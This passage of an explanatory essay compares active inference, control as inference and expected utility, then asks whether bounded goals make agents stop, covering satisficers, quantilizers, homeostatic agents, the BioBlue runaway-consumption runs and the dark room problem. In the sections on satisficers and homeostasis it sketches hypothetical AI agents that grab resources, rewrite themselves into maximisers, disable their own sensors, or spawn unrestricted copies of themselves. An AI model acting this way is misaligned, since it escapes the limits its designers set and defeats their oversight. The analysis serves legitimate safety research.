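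Like Wentworth, Millidge and colleagues build the desire distribution from rewards, using *e* to the power of the reward. Their printed formula has a minus sign in front of the reward, but they describe the most rewarding observation as the most desired, which requires a plus sign.

To compare the objectives, let *p* be the probability of an outcome under a plan and *d* its probability in the desire distribution. Adding up over all outcomes:

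divergence = Σ *p* log(*p*/*d*) = Σ *p* log *p* − Σ *p* log *d*

The sum of *p* log *p* is minus the entropy of the expected outcomes, and the sum of *p* log *d* is the evidence score. Rearranging gives:

evidence = −divergence − entropy

An agent with the evidence objective therefore has a reason to make its future less varied, which an agent with the divergence objective lacks. The diner's plans show how much this matters:

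| Plan | Evidence | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always curry | −1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin flip between curry and pizza | −1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Random dinner in the desired proportions | −1.75 bits | 1.75 bits | 0 bits |

The two objectives rank these plans in opposite orders. A diner with the evidence objective eats curry every night, while one with the divergence objective eats it half the nights on average.

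Millidge and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation. The desire distribution had two peaks, and the agent could choose the position and width of two peaks in its own distribution. With the evidence objective, the agent put almost all its probability in a narrow peak at the highest point of the desire distribution, while with the divergence objective it reproduced the desire distribution almost exactly.

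Forecasters cannot change the entropy of the source, so the forecast with the lowest log loss also has the lowest KL divergence, and they never have to choose between the two scores. An agent can change the source, so the two scores can rank its options differently.

The scale of the utilities now matters. Doubling them makes no difference to the diner with the evidence objective, but the diner with the divergence objective now has curry on 73% of nights instead of 50%. Multiplying them by ten raises this to 99.9%, and the two objectives become almost identical. The scale is arbitrary in ordinary decision theory, so anyone who replaces expected utility with a divergence has to specify it separately.

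### Information and noise

Millidge and colleagues introduced the divergence objective mainly to explain curiosity. If hidden states cause the agent's observations, the entropy of those observations has two parts:

entropy = ambiguity + information gain

Ambiguity is again the part that comes from unreliable senses. Substituting this into the previous formula gives:

divergence = −evidence − ambiguity − information gain

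Other things being equal, an agent can lower its divergence by learning more about hidden states. The evidence objective doesn't directly reward this learning. According to Millidge and colleagues, this is why many reinforcement learning methods explore only by making their actions more random, which is too slow when there are many possible actions.

But ambiguity also lowers the divergence, so the divergence objective rewards varied observations whether the variety comes from information or from noise. The divergence is the risk from the earlier thermometer example, which alone gave the agent no reason to turn on the light. Expected free energy avoids this by adding the ambiguity back as a penalty.

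### Choosing the worse option one time in ten

Millidge and colleagues also use the divergence objective to explain probability matching. If one option pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, someone who wants the most money should always choose the first. In experiments, people often choose it only about 90% of the time, even though they seem to have learned the odds.

If the desire distribution over the two options is also 90% and 10%, the scores in nats are:

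| Strategy | Evidence | Entropy | Divergence | Average payout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better option | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 90% |
| Choose the better option 90% of the time | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 82% |

The evidence objective favours always choosing the better option, and the divergence objective favours matching. On this account, matching costs some money in a simple task but helps when the odds can change, because the person keeps exploring.

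The explanation depends heavily on the assumption that the desire distribution copies the payout rates. If the agent instead makes each option's desired probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its average payout, 0.9 or 0.1, it chooses the better option 69% of the time. If the desire distribution covers only whether the agent gets paid, and gives getting paid a probability of at least 90%, the agent always chooses the better option, since any mixture of the two would pay less often. The divergence objective can therefore produce matching, but it predicts matching only with an extra assumption about what people want.

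Matching has several rival explanations. Some researchers have treated it as plain irrationality. Others suggest that people are looking for patterns in the sequence of wins, or that they keep checking the worse option in case the odds change. Someone looking for a pattern should stop matching once convinced that there is none, and someone guarding against change should stop once convinced that the odds are fixed. An agent that minimises the divergence in the table should keep matching in both cases. Millidge and colleagues call for more experiments on whether people use either objective, and allow that human behaviour may fit neither.

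### Planning by assuming success

Engineers can use the same conversion from rewards to probabilities to choose actions. In control as inference, a planner computes which actions are probable given that its plan succeeded. Decision transformers similarly generate actions to match a specified result.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts with a model of how actions change the state of the world and adds a yes-or-no variable for whether each step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is *e* to the power of the reward, which is a valid probability only if the reward is zero or negative. The planner then assumes "yes" at every step and calculates the probability of each action.

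If the effect of every action is certain, the probability of a course of action is proportional to *e* to the power of its total reward. Suppose a driver has two routes home, with rewards of −1 and −3. The first is about 7.4 times as probable as the second, so the planner takes it 88% of the time. If both rewards were ten times as large, the planner would almost never take the second route. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same pattern with a "temperature" that divides the rewards. As the temperature falls to zero, the planner's equations become the standard ones for maximising reward.

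The planner works backwards from the last step, calculating for each state the probability that all the remaining steps will be optimal. The logarithm of this probability serves the same purpose as the critic in an actor-critic system, which forecasts the reward still to come. The translation lets researchers try any new method of approximate inference as a method of planning. They can also use the same model to infer someone's rewards from their behaviour.

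When chance affects the result, however, this planner also assumes good luck, like the one that expected its lottery ticket to win. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of −3, and another has a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of −10. The gamble is worse, with an average reward of −9. But the planner averages *e* to the power of each reward before taking the logarithm, which gives the gamble a score of about −2.3. This is higher than −3, so the planner chooses the gamble. Levine's correction lets the planner infer its own actions but keeps the probabilities of their outcomes fixed, so the gamble scores −9.

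### The walkway and the chest

Abram Demski's further objection concerns long plans. In his example, a video game character can walk north, south, east or west at each step. A nearby chest brings success 10% of the time and otherwise makes the walkway across an abyss disappear. A box at the far end of the walkway, thirty steps north, always brings success. The character knows all this and should obviously cross.

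A planner that conditions on success needs a prior probability for each action, and the usual choice is to treat all four directions as equally likely. Thirty steps north in a row then have a prior probability of 4⁻³⁰, or about 9 in 10¹⁹. If opening the chest takes one action with a prior probability of one in four, opening it and succeeding has a probability of 2.5%, about 3 × 10¹⁶ times that of the thirty steps. Given success, the planner therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to having opened the chest.

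A character who decides to cross can keep walking north, so the length of the walkway does not make crossing unlikely. The mistake is to treat the character's own future steps as rolls of a four-sided die.

Demski adds that these planners keep using worse plans in proportion to how often those plans succeed, even when there is nothing left to learn. With equal priors on the 90% and 10% options, conditioning on a payout gives exactly the 90/10 split seen in the experiments. Probability matching therefore doesn't specifically support the divergence objective.

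Whether a planner opens the chest depends on the type of inference. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Applied to the walkway, they give different answers:

| Type of inference | What the planner finds | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The probability of each action, added up over everything that might follow, including its own later actions | Chest |
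| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable course of events, given success | Walkway |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaged over chance | Walkway |
| Planning | The best rule for choosing an action in each state, averaged over chance | Walkway |

The last three avoid the trap because they search for the best actions instead of averaging over all of them. MAP inference has its own problem with chance, because it considers only one course of events for each plan. It would choose a plan that succeeds 20% of the time in a single way over one that always succeeds, but in any of ten equally likely ways. Marginal MAP fixes every action in advance, so its plans cannot respond to what happens along the way.

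Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that only planning inference gives the same answers as value iteration, a standard exact method for maximising reward. The older types of inference are adequate only when outcomes depend little on chance. Tests on artificial problems and on tasks from a planning competition supported this.

Their method also has a setting that controls how strongly it favours risky choices. At 1, the gamble between 0 and −10 scores −2.3, as before. At 0.1 it scores −8.4, and as the setting approaches zero, the score approaches the true average of −9.

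With Levine's correction, the planner also crosses instead of opening the chest, provided the reward for success is above about 45. It still incurs a penalty for acting less randomly, equal to the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4, for each deliberate step. The total penalty is about 42 for crossing and 1.4 for opening the chest, but opening the chest brings only a tenth of the reward on average.

So control as inference can reproduce ordinary planning, but only if its designer prevents the planner from assuming it can choose random outcomes and from treating its own actions as random.

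### Whether active inference includes expected utility

Some supporters of active inference claim that it is more general than expected utility theory, not just a translation of it. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) argue that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory", and that in theory one can rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets its assumptions as active inference. They treat log probabilities as utilities, so the part of expected free energy that concerns preferences becomes expected utility. Expected free energy also includes information gain, which expected utility theory lacks.

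One of their assumptions is that a detailed enough description of the environment would determine everything the agent does. Any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies the assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with *some* set of predictions and preferences. But an observer can choose those predictions and preferences to fit the behaviour, so the result leaves open what is going on inside the agent. The same is true of the theorem that lets an observer attribute a model to every good regulator.

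In this version, the agent's preferences need not be separate from its predictions. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, notes that Da Costa and colleagues use one model for both. The agent uses the model to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action, and its preferences are what the same model predicts when no action is specified. This comes close to the first view and has a similar weakness, because the agent will prefer whatever result it usually gets, like the visitor who kept ordering spaghetti.

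In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) challenges the claim with examples, two of which come from supporters of active inference. In one, an agent has two moves in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a loss of 1, and the agent cannot leave an arm after entering it. A cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm has the reward. Supporters had argued that an expected utility agent would not care about the cue. Kuhn replies that guessing is worth 0 on average and reading the cue first is worth 1, so the agent should read it.

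In the other maze, the agent can leave a wrong arm and correct its mistake. Guessing then gives a total of 0 or 2, while reading the cue always gives 1. An agent that values only the average total is indifferent between them, but a risk-averse agent reads the cue. For example, if its utility is the square root of the total, guessing gives an average utility of 0.71 and reading the cue gives 1.

Kuhn gives the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The path up the first succeeds 60% of the time and reaches a height of 1 kilometre. The path up the second succeeds 40% of the time and reaches 1.5 kilometres. A failed climb ends in a chasm at a height of 0. Both paths have an average height of 0.6 kilometres and the same outcome entropy, so an active inference agent whose desire distribution comes directly from the heights is indifferent between them. A risk-averse expected utility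 agent, however, prefers the first mountain.

Active inference could reproduce the risk-averse choice if its desire distribution came from the climber's utilities instead of the heights. Kuhn accepts this but doubts that such personal utilities fit a theory meant to derive behaviour from physics. The examples refute the claim that expected utility agents ignore useful information. They are weaker evidence against the claim that active inference can reproduce these agents' choices, because a desire distribution can encode almost any preference.

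Kuhn then makes the comparison exact by adding a penalty for the information an expected utility agent uses in deciding. If the agent's preferences do not depend on which action it takes, its goal becomes the divergence objective. This is the same as active inference when the agent can see every state, but differs from it by the ambiguity term when some states are hidden.

The maximum occupancy principle, which Kiefer also discusses, reverses the usual order of means and ends. Under this principle, an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible, and it seeks food because a dead agent has no variety. This works in simulations where death is a state in which nothing further happens. Kiefer objects that the decay of a real body increases physical entropy, so an agent without a built-in boundary between itself and the world should favour death. Whether the agent acts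 to stay alive therefore depends on how its designer models death.

Theories that can describe almost any agent are hard to test by checking whether they fit an agent's behaviour. Jeremy Gillen, who works on AI alignment, suggests comparing them by what they help people build. Control as inference does well by this standard, since Millidge and colleagues credit it with more stable and more effective reinforcement learning algorithms. Wentworth's result is harder to judge this way, because he offered it as a possible foundation for a theory of agents, not as a design for one.

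## Whether an error that cannot fall below zero makes an agent stop

A thermostat that has brought a room to its set point does nothing more until the temperature changes. If goal pursuit is error control, other agents with a definite target should also stop when they reach it. But if each objective can be rewritten as the other, zero error is only the highest point on a utility scale, and the agent may still have reason to keep working. The two views therefore differ on how agents behave as well as on terminology. The answer also matters in practice because some AI researchers hope to make powerful systems safer by giving them goals they can finish.

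### A ceiling on utility

Suppose three heater settings would leave a room 0, 1 or 4 degrees from its set point. An agent that minimises the error chooses the first setting. An agent that maximises minus the error chooses the same one, because the settings then have utilities of 0, −1 and −4. Adding 100 to each utility or doubling them all (both affine changes) would not change the choice. The agent therefore chooses the same setting whether an engineer writes "minimise" or "maximise", and whether the scale ends at zero or at 100.

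A ceiling limits how much an agent can gain by doing more. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example of a goal without a ceiling is that of an AI system that makes as many paperclips as possible. If its utility is the number of paperclips, the millionth adds as much utility as the first, and the system has a reason to make another whenever doing so loses less than one unit of utility. An agent that wants exactly ten paperclips gains nothing from making an eleventh.

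An upper limit on utility makes an agent stop only if the agent can reach it. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips divided by that number plus one. Nine paperclips are worth 0.9 and 99 are worth 0.99, so utility never reaches 1 and another paperclip always increases it.

### One more check

An agent may never be certain that it has met even a modest target. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips would always gain more by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping, because its sensors may be faulty or its memory of making the paperclips may be false.

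Suppose such an agent is 99% sure that it has hit its target, and that success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Its expected utility is 0.99, so all further checking can add at most 0.01, and any check whose effort reduces utility by more than that isn't worth doing. Suppose also that each check finds and corrects half of the remaining mistakes. The first check adds 0.005, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125 and the fourth about 0.0006. The agent stops after three checks if the effort of each one reduces utility by 0.001, but it never stops if there is no such reduction.

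An agent that counts objects has no such limit. Even if it is certain it has a million paperclips, one more is worth a full unit.

The ceiling therefore stops the agent only if continuing uses up something the agent values. People who check that they locked the door soon stop because they have other things to do, but an agent with a single goal has no other use for its time or for other people's electricity and land. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online post about whether such a machine could ever halt, quotes a passage in which the agent keeps acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, so the tiny gains from testing are enough to keep it going.

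The size of the ceiling matters for the same reason. A bounded goal with a high ceiling can still dominate the agent's other goals. If success is worth a million units and the other goals are worth one unit each, eliminating a remaining 1% chance of failure is worth 10,000 units, so the agent will neglect everything else for a long time.

### Tolerance bands and deadlines

Engineers often avoid endless small corrections by using a tolerance band, a range in which the error counts as zero. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes such ranges for artificial agents. Each internal variable, such as available energy or heat, has a preferred range with lower and upper limits, which can be soft so that small departures count for little.

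The band has to apply to the agent's own estimate of its error to remove the incentive to keep checking. An agent that accepts anything from nine to eleven paperclips may still be only 99% sure that the true number is in that range, so checks that use no resources remain worthwhile. But if any expected error below 0.02 counts as zero, the same agent's expected error of 0.01 counts as zero, and more checking gains nothing. The agent is then indifferent between checking and stopping, so its designer also needs a rule that it does nothing when no action would help.

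*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers a similar goal, to succeed with some probability below 1, and objects that the machine could never be certain it had reached that probability. The objection is sound if the machine has to discover the probability as a fact about the world. It is much weaker if the machine only compares a number it has already calculated with a threshold, as a thermostat compares its reading with the set temperature.

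A deadline is another way to make checking pointless. J. Dmitri Gallow suggested that an AI system whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for extra resources, because acquiring them would delay the milk. That is true until it delivers the milk, but afterwards it could still gain by checking that the delivery happened. If the instruction is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does after the tenth minute can affect its success. But the deadline doesn't limit what it does during those ten minutes.

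A 2026 blog post that builds on Ngo's goal-models treats "close enough" as a basic operation of minds. Thirsty people, for example, drink roughly enough water and move on, without calculating the ideal amount. The post suggests that minds round small errors down to zero because attention and communication are limited. One layer of the brain can send only so much information to the next, so it leaves out minor discrepancies. Switching between tasks is also inefficient, so it makes sense to do one until the result is good enough and then start another.

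These reduce utility, as a check does, so an agent that maximises utility would also learn to stop. If they reduced it by less, a maximiser would become fussier, but an agent with a fixed tolerance would not. The author thinks AI systems trained alongside other agents will probably have a "good enough" drive at first, but expects it to break under strong optimisation because the systems that do best at open-ended tasks will be those in which it is weakest. Similarly, people who are content to be mayor of a medium-sized city don't become president. The argument is plausible wherever developers select for open-ended achievement, but the post includes no experiment to test it.

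### Satisficers

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Bostrom argues that this rule would not reliably make an agent stop, because many plans may be good enough and nothing in the rule favours the modest ones. If the first plan the agent thinks of is the one a maximiser would choose, it will pass the threshold and the agent will carry it out.

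Stuart Armstrong went further in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set threshold. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the threshold is 9, a 90% chance of having made ten paperclips is enough. Armstrong argues that if such an agent can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to pass the threshold. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure.

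A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. A game-show contestant needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips. If she loses the opening coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser, she would wait for the 10, which would raise her expected prize to 9. She therefore has a reason to become a maximiser before the toss.

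She could get the same result by deciding at the start to refuse the 9 and keeping to that plan. Armstrong accepts that an agent able to do this would not need to rewrite itself, but replies that it would already behave like a maximiser. Another reader pointed out that when several complete plans pass the threshold, such an agent can still choose one that isn't the best. An agent that has already passed its threshold also has no reason to change. Armstrong's argument shows that satisficing doesn't reliably prevent maximising, a weaker claim than the title of his post suggests.

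The agent's behaviour also depends on whether the designer limits expected value or the value of each outcome. Suppose an agent can make nine paperclips for certain or take a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹. The gamble has an expected yield of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. If instead no outcome can be worth more than nine paperclips, the gamble is worth almost nothing and the agent makes the nine. This agent is safer with gambles, but it is an ordinary maximiser with capped utility, and it has the checking problem again.

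Attempts to repair the satisficer can backfire too. A designer might require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold after passing it. A commenter on Armstrong's post notes that the agent could then switch off its own sensors to keep bad news from lowering its estimate.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is designed for restraint in a different way. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person in the same job would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top part of the distribution, say the best 1%.

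With that setting, no action is more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. If people would do something disastrous one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds even if the disastrous action scores highest on the agent's own measure, and whether or not the goal has a ceiling. It also makes the agent unlikely to build a maximiser, as long as people rarely do so.

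The guarantee weakens with repeated use. Over 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Choosing from the best 0.01% instead of the best 1% would usually get better results, but it raises the limit on the risk of each decision to one in 100. The restraint comes from the base distribution, so a designer has to know which ordinary behaviour is safe enough to imitate.

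### Several needs at once

Animals have many bounded needs, and they stop drinking partly because they also have to eat and sleep. Homeostasis is the process of keeping quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. A homeostatic agent has a set point for each need and adds up the squared errors:

total error = Σ weight × (set point − actual value)²

Suppose food and water have equal weights. If the agent is 5 units short of each, the total is 25 + 25 = 50. If it is 10 units short of food and has the right amount of water, the total is 100. Without the squares, both totals would be 10, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the more balanced case.

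Squaring the errors makes the largest one the most urgent to correct. Cutting an error from 10 units to 9 reduces the total by 19, while cutting one from 1 unit to 0 reduces it by 1. As the agent nears a set point, the benefit of correcting that error further approaches zero, so even a slight need elsewhere becomes more pressing. Excess also counts as an error, so drinking 5 units too much is as bad as drinking 5 too little.

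Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns such errors into rewards. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes a "drive" that is never below zero and can be the distance from the set point. The reward at each step is proportional to how much the drive fell in that step. An agent that brings its drive from 10 to 0 earns 10 units in total, however it gets there, and can earn no more until something raises the drive again.

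The agent gains nothing by making itself hungry and then eating. Letting the drive rise by 4 units gives a reward of −4, and removing the hunger gives a reward of 4. These agents also usually give later rewards slightly less weight. If the weight falls by a tenth at each step, a meal one step later is worth 3.6, and the agent loses 0.4 overall.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued that AI systems should have goals of this kind. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), he accepts that some goals, such as earning money, have no natural limit, and proposes diminishing returns for those. For example, if utility is the sum of the square roots of two amounts, 5 units of gold and 5 of silver have a utility of 4.47, while 10 of gold and none of silver have a utility of 3.16.

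An agent with several bounded needs has a reason to stop checking its paperclips, because checking takes time away from its other needs. But an agent that can copy itself may not have to choose. A reader of Pihlakas's work imagined a lazy AI system whose goal is to have 100 paperclips in a bin and which finds all effort slightly unpleasant. It could rent a server, copy its own program without the part that makes it lazy, and leave the copy to guard the bin forever. Pihlakas replied that the agent should be responsible for whatever its copies do, and that a well-designed copy would also have to care about the agent's other needs. Squared errors don't ensure this, so it would have to be added to the design. Pihlakas considers homeostasis necessary but not sufficient for safety.

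### Agents that have to stop eating

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes balancing several objectives as a basic ability of all animals and one of the hardest things for current AI. Pihlakas built benchmarks that test part of this claim. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid for 400 steps. In the simplest task, it scores points for eating, without limit. In the homeostatic tasks, it also loses points whenever the amount of food in its body is too low or too high. Later tasks add a need for drink, and then gold that the agent can collect without limit.

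The agents included several standard reinforcement learning methods, each of which practised for about a million steps. One was DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward from each action. Pihlakas also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. It received a description of the grid in words, practised for one episode with the rewards visible, and then played one test episode without them. Average scores were as follows, with a different layout for practice and testing:

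| Task | Random actions | DQN (simplest network) | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink within ranges, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfect when more food was always better. When the right amount was limited, they did about as badly as an agent that moved at random. A short set of hand-written rules scored well, so the task wasn't too hard. Using the same layout for training and testing helped DQN only a little, raising its score for keeping food within a range to −72.91.

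These totals don't show that the agents overate. Another method, A2C, found almost no food in the first task and scored about −92 in the second, so starving can produce a score as low as GPT-4o-mini's. For budget reasons, Pihlakas gave the language model only one trial of each task. The benchmarks are good evidence that these agents failed to keep a quantity within a range, but weak evidence about why.

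### Language models that lose their target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid in *BioBlue* to see the failures more clearly. At each step, a language model read the current level of one or two quantities and replied with how much to consume. The levels also drifted at random. After each step, the model saw a reward that was highest at the target and fell on either side. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each completed ten 100-step trials of every task.

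Both models usually held one quantity at its target. With two independent quantities, they often started well and then began to consume far too much of one. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept the first quantity within about ten units of its target throughout. By step 29 the second was 298 units too high, and the model then consumed another 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 units above its target.

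The models also had trouble with two goals that had no limit but gave diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing ten units a step between them, gradually shifted towards the first, and from step 11 gave it all ten. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, although an even split would have earned more. Telling the models to balance the goals helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

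Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models may be biased towards maximising a single objective without limit, even if they look balanced at first. But the runaway consumption of a bounded quantity did not maximise the reward, because every unit above the target lowered it, and the model had this information. If the model was maximising anything, it was the amount consumed, which nobody had asked it to maximise.

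Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, also suggest a simpler explanation, that the model was copying its own earlier answers. Language models learn by predicting text, and after 10, 15, 20 and 25, the obvious next number is 30. If so, the runaway is a failure of goal pursuit caused by prediction. They list other possible explanations too. The models may fall back on maximising when confused, their training may have added up separate objectives without diminishing returns, or long repetitive tasks may have an effect similar to stress. Deleting the model's earlier answers while leaving the current levels unchanged could test for self-copying. If the model then returned to the target, the pattern in its answers was probably the cause.

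Researchers at Anthropic ask whether AI failures in general reflect the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or incoherent behaviour that serves no consistent goal. The *BioBlue* runs are hard to place in either category because they are too regular to be random, but a model can continue a pattern without aiming to get more of something.

The paper gives no overall scores or failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues prefer to examine single runs because the failures begin at different times and involve different quantities, so averaging would hide them. That is a good reason to publish examples, but it doesn't show how common the failures are. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best current ones. The runs do show that a reward with a clear peak doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop there.

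### Target states and success metrics

Another blog post's distinction between target states and success metrics helps describe this gap. Target states are the situations an agent's actions aim at, and success metrics measure how valuable a situation is. For a person, eating an ice cream may be a target state, while the brain's reward signal carries the success metric. An agent usually acquires its target states by learning which situations score well on the metric.

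A limit on the training score needn't limit the goal an agent learns. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each delivery it completes and can never score more than 1 per task. If every practice delivery involved picking up boxes, the robot might learn to pick up boxes whenever it sees them, and it would continue after the delivery. Training on a score with no limit can also produce a habit with a natural end, as when a salesperson on unlimited commission learns to stop work at six.

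Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that reward shapes what a trained agent comes to aim at but isn't itself the aim. The post's author mostly agrees but thinks agents that keep learning also need a success metric to choose between pursuing a known target and looking for a better one. Such an agent might reach its target and still have a reason to explore. An agent whose training has ended keeps its target states, so whether it stops depends on those states and no longer on the metric.

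Expected utility theory obscures this distinction because it uses one function both to describe what the agent wants and to score how well it is doing. The argument about ceilings is therefore correct for an agent that maximises the function its designer wrote down, but we can infer much less from it about an agent that learned its goals from rewards.

### When a predictor runs out of improvements

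A predictor also has diminishing returns as its loss nears the entropy. After a forecaster has seen 1,000 tosses of the coin with unknown bias, another 1,000 would reduce its loss by less than 0.0004 bits per forecast. If collecting more tosses takes any time, effort or money, a forecaster with only a few predictions to make should stop collecting them.

The gain depends on how often the forecaster will use what it learns. Over a million later forecasts, the second thousand tosses would save about 360 bits, which might be well worth the effort. Likewise, an improvement too small to justify much effort for one of the paperclip checker's answers can justify a lot when it applies to a million of them.

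Two differences remain. Some sources keep supplying new patterns, as English text seems to, so the benefit of further learning shrinks more slowly than it does for a coin. Also, the entropy is generally unknown, so the forecaster can't set a tolerance band around it. Engineers who train predictive models often use early stopping instead, which ends training when the loss on fresh data has not improved for a while. This rule can't distinguish a model that has reached the floor from one that is temporarily stuck, and the engineers decide how long to wait.

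## What an agent does when it acts in order to predict well

A forecaster whose model has stopped improving can still lower its loss by choosing something easier to forecast. Someone who forecasts London's rain could move to the Sahara and be right far more often without learning more about the weather. If all action serves prediction, as many supporters of active inference believe, people should have some desire to move to the Sahara. If goals are separate from predictions, only an agent that cares only about accuracy would make the move.

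Suppose an agent can choose between three rooms, with these losses in bits per observation:

| Room | Loss on arrival | Loss after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Dark and silent | 0 | 0 |
| Television showing static | 8 | 8 |
| Piano and sheet music | 5 | 2 |

An agent that tries to keep its prediction loss low stays in the dark room, while one rewarded for high loss watches the television. An agent rewarded for reducing its loss plays the piano until it stops improving.

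### The dark room problem

The first agent's choice is known as the dark room problem, an objection to theories that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) points out that a few hours in a dark, silent room would bore most people, and weeks would be unbearable. Yet Christiano's second algorithm, an agent that plans ahead to make its observations less surprising, should have no reason to leave.

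Hunger need not give the agent a reason to leave, because it is easy to predict when nothing else is happening. Sun and Firestone quote Klein, who imagines lying in the room and correctly predicting everything that will happen: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Thornton, Friston and Clark gave the standard reply in a 2012 dialogue. Friston distinguishes how much the sensory input varies from how surprising it is under the agent's model. Constant darkness doesn't vary, but if the model always gives it a probability of 1%, each observation of it carries 6.6 bits of surprise, more than the piano gives a beginner. Similarly, a football fan who arrives to find the stadium empty is surprised, although an empty stadium is less eventful than a match. On this account, evolution shaped the models, so cave-dwelling animals expect darkness while most others expect light and food.

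This reply allows for an agent that leaves the room, but it may not explain why people do. Thornton worries in the dialogue that if theorists can give the agent any model they like, the claim that the agent reduces surprise becomes true by definition. Sun and Firestone compare the reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that Skinner could explain any behaviour this way. The explanation "People dance because they predict that they won't stay still" has the same weakness. Klein adds that a theory must not only fit behaviour but also show how a brain with limited space, speed and energy produces it.

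In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark try to explain where an agent's predictions come from. Animals are born with very precise predictions about their bodily needs, and they acquire others from habit and from other people. A hunger striker goes without food because a prediction based on their ideals has temporarily become more precise than the one about their need for food. A goal can also turn back into an ordinary belief, as may happen when a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths finds that she isn't. Van de Cruys and colleagues call the useful predictions optimistic because acting on them brings about good outcomes that the evidence did not yet support.

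Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily prediction comes true. They doubt that anyone would stay. A defender could answer that people also predict seeing friends and going for walks, but then "optimistic" seems to mean "predicting what you want". An ascetic would predict a day of solitary meditation, and someone else would predict a feast. The theorist must already know what each person wants before deciding which prediction to give them.

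Their better argument concerns pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions about one's own behaviour drive action, the forecast should make the person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage the drinking. Defenders of this view could reply that the forecast isn't precise enough to move the body. But people can be very sure of their own bad habits and still act against them, so confidence alone can't turn a prediction into a goal.

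### Leaving the room to learn

Another reply is that exploring now makes for better predictions later. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent minimising error over the long term will accept more error in the short term to reduce its uncertainty. The paper formalises this with expected free energy, which includes a reward for information gain. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) had already made a similar case using the entropy term in the divergence objective. When someone likes several outcomes about equally, this term favours trying them all, which might explain why people vary their choice of chocolate bar more than their choice of car.

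The long-term argument is weaker when the agent can choose where to live. A month at the piano cuts the loss there from 5 bits to 2, but the loss in the dark room is zero whether or not the agent can play. Practice lowers its future loss only if it will have to listen to music again. The agent will prefer the piano only if it desires music or is rewarded for information as such. Seth and colleagues say that the reward for information arises naturally from the mathematics, but in most of the derivations published in 2025 and 2026 it had to be added separately.

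Sun and Firestone also ask how long the long term is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and the predicted behaviour differs in each case. People replay songs they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip, although neither activity would do much to improve their future predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, not as a hypothesis that a counterexample could refute.

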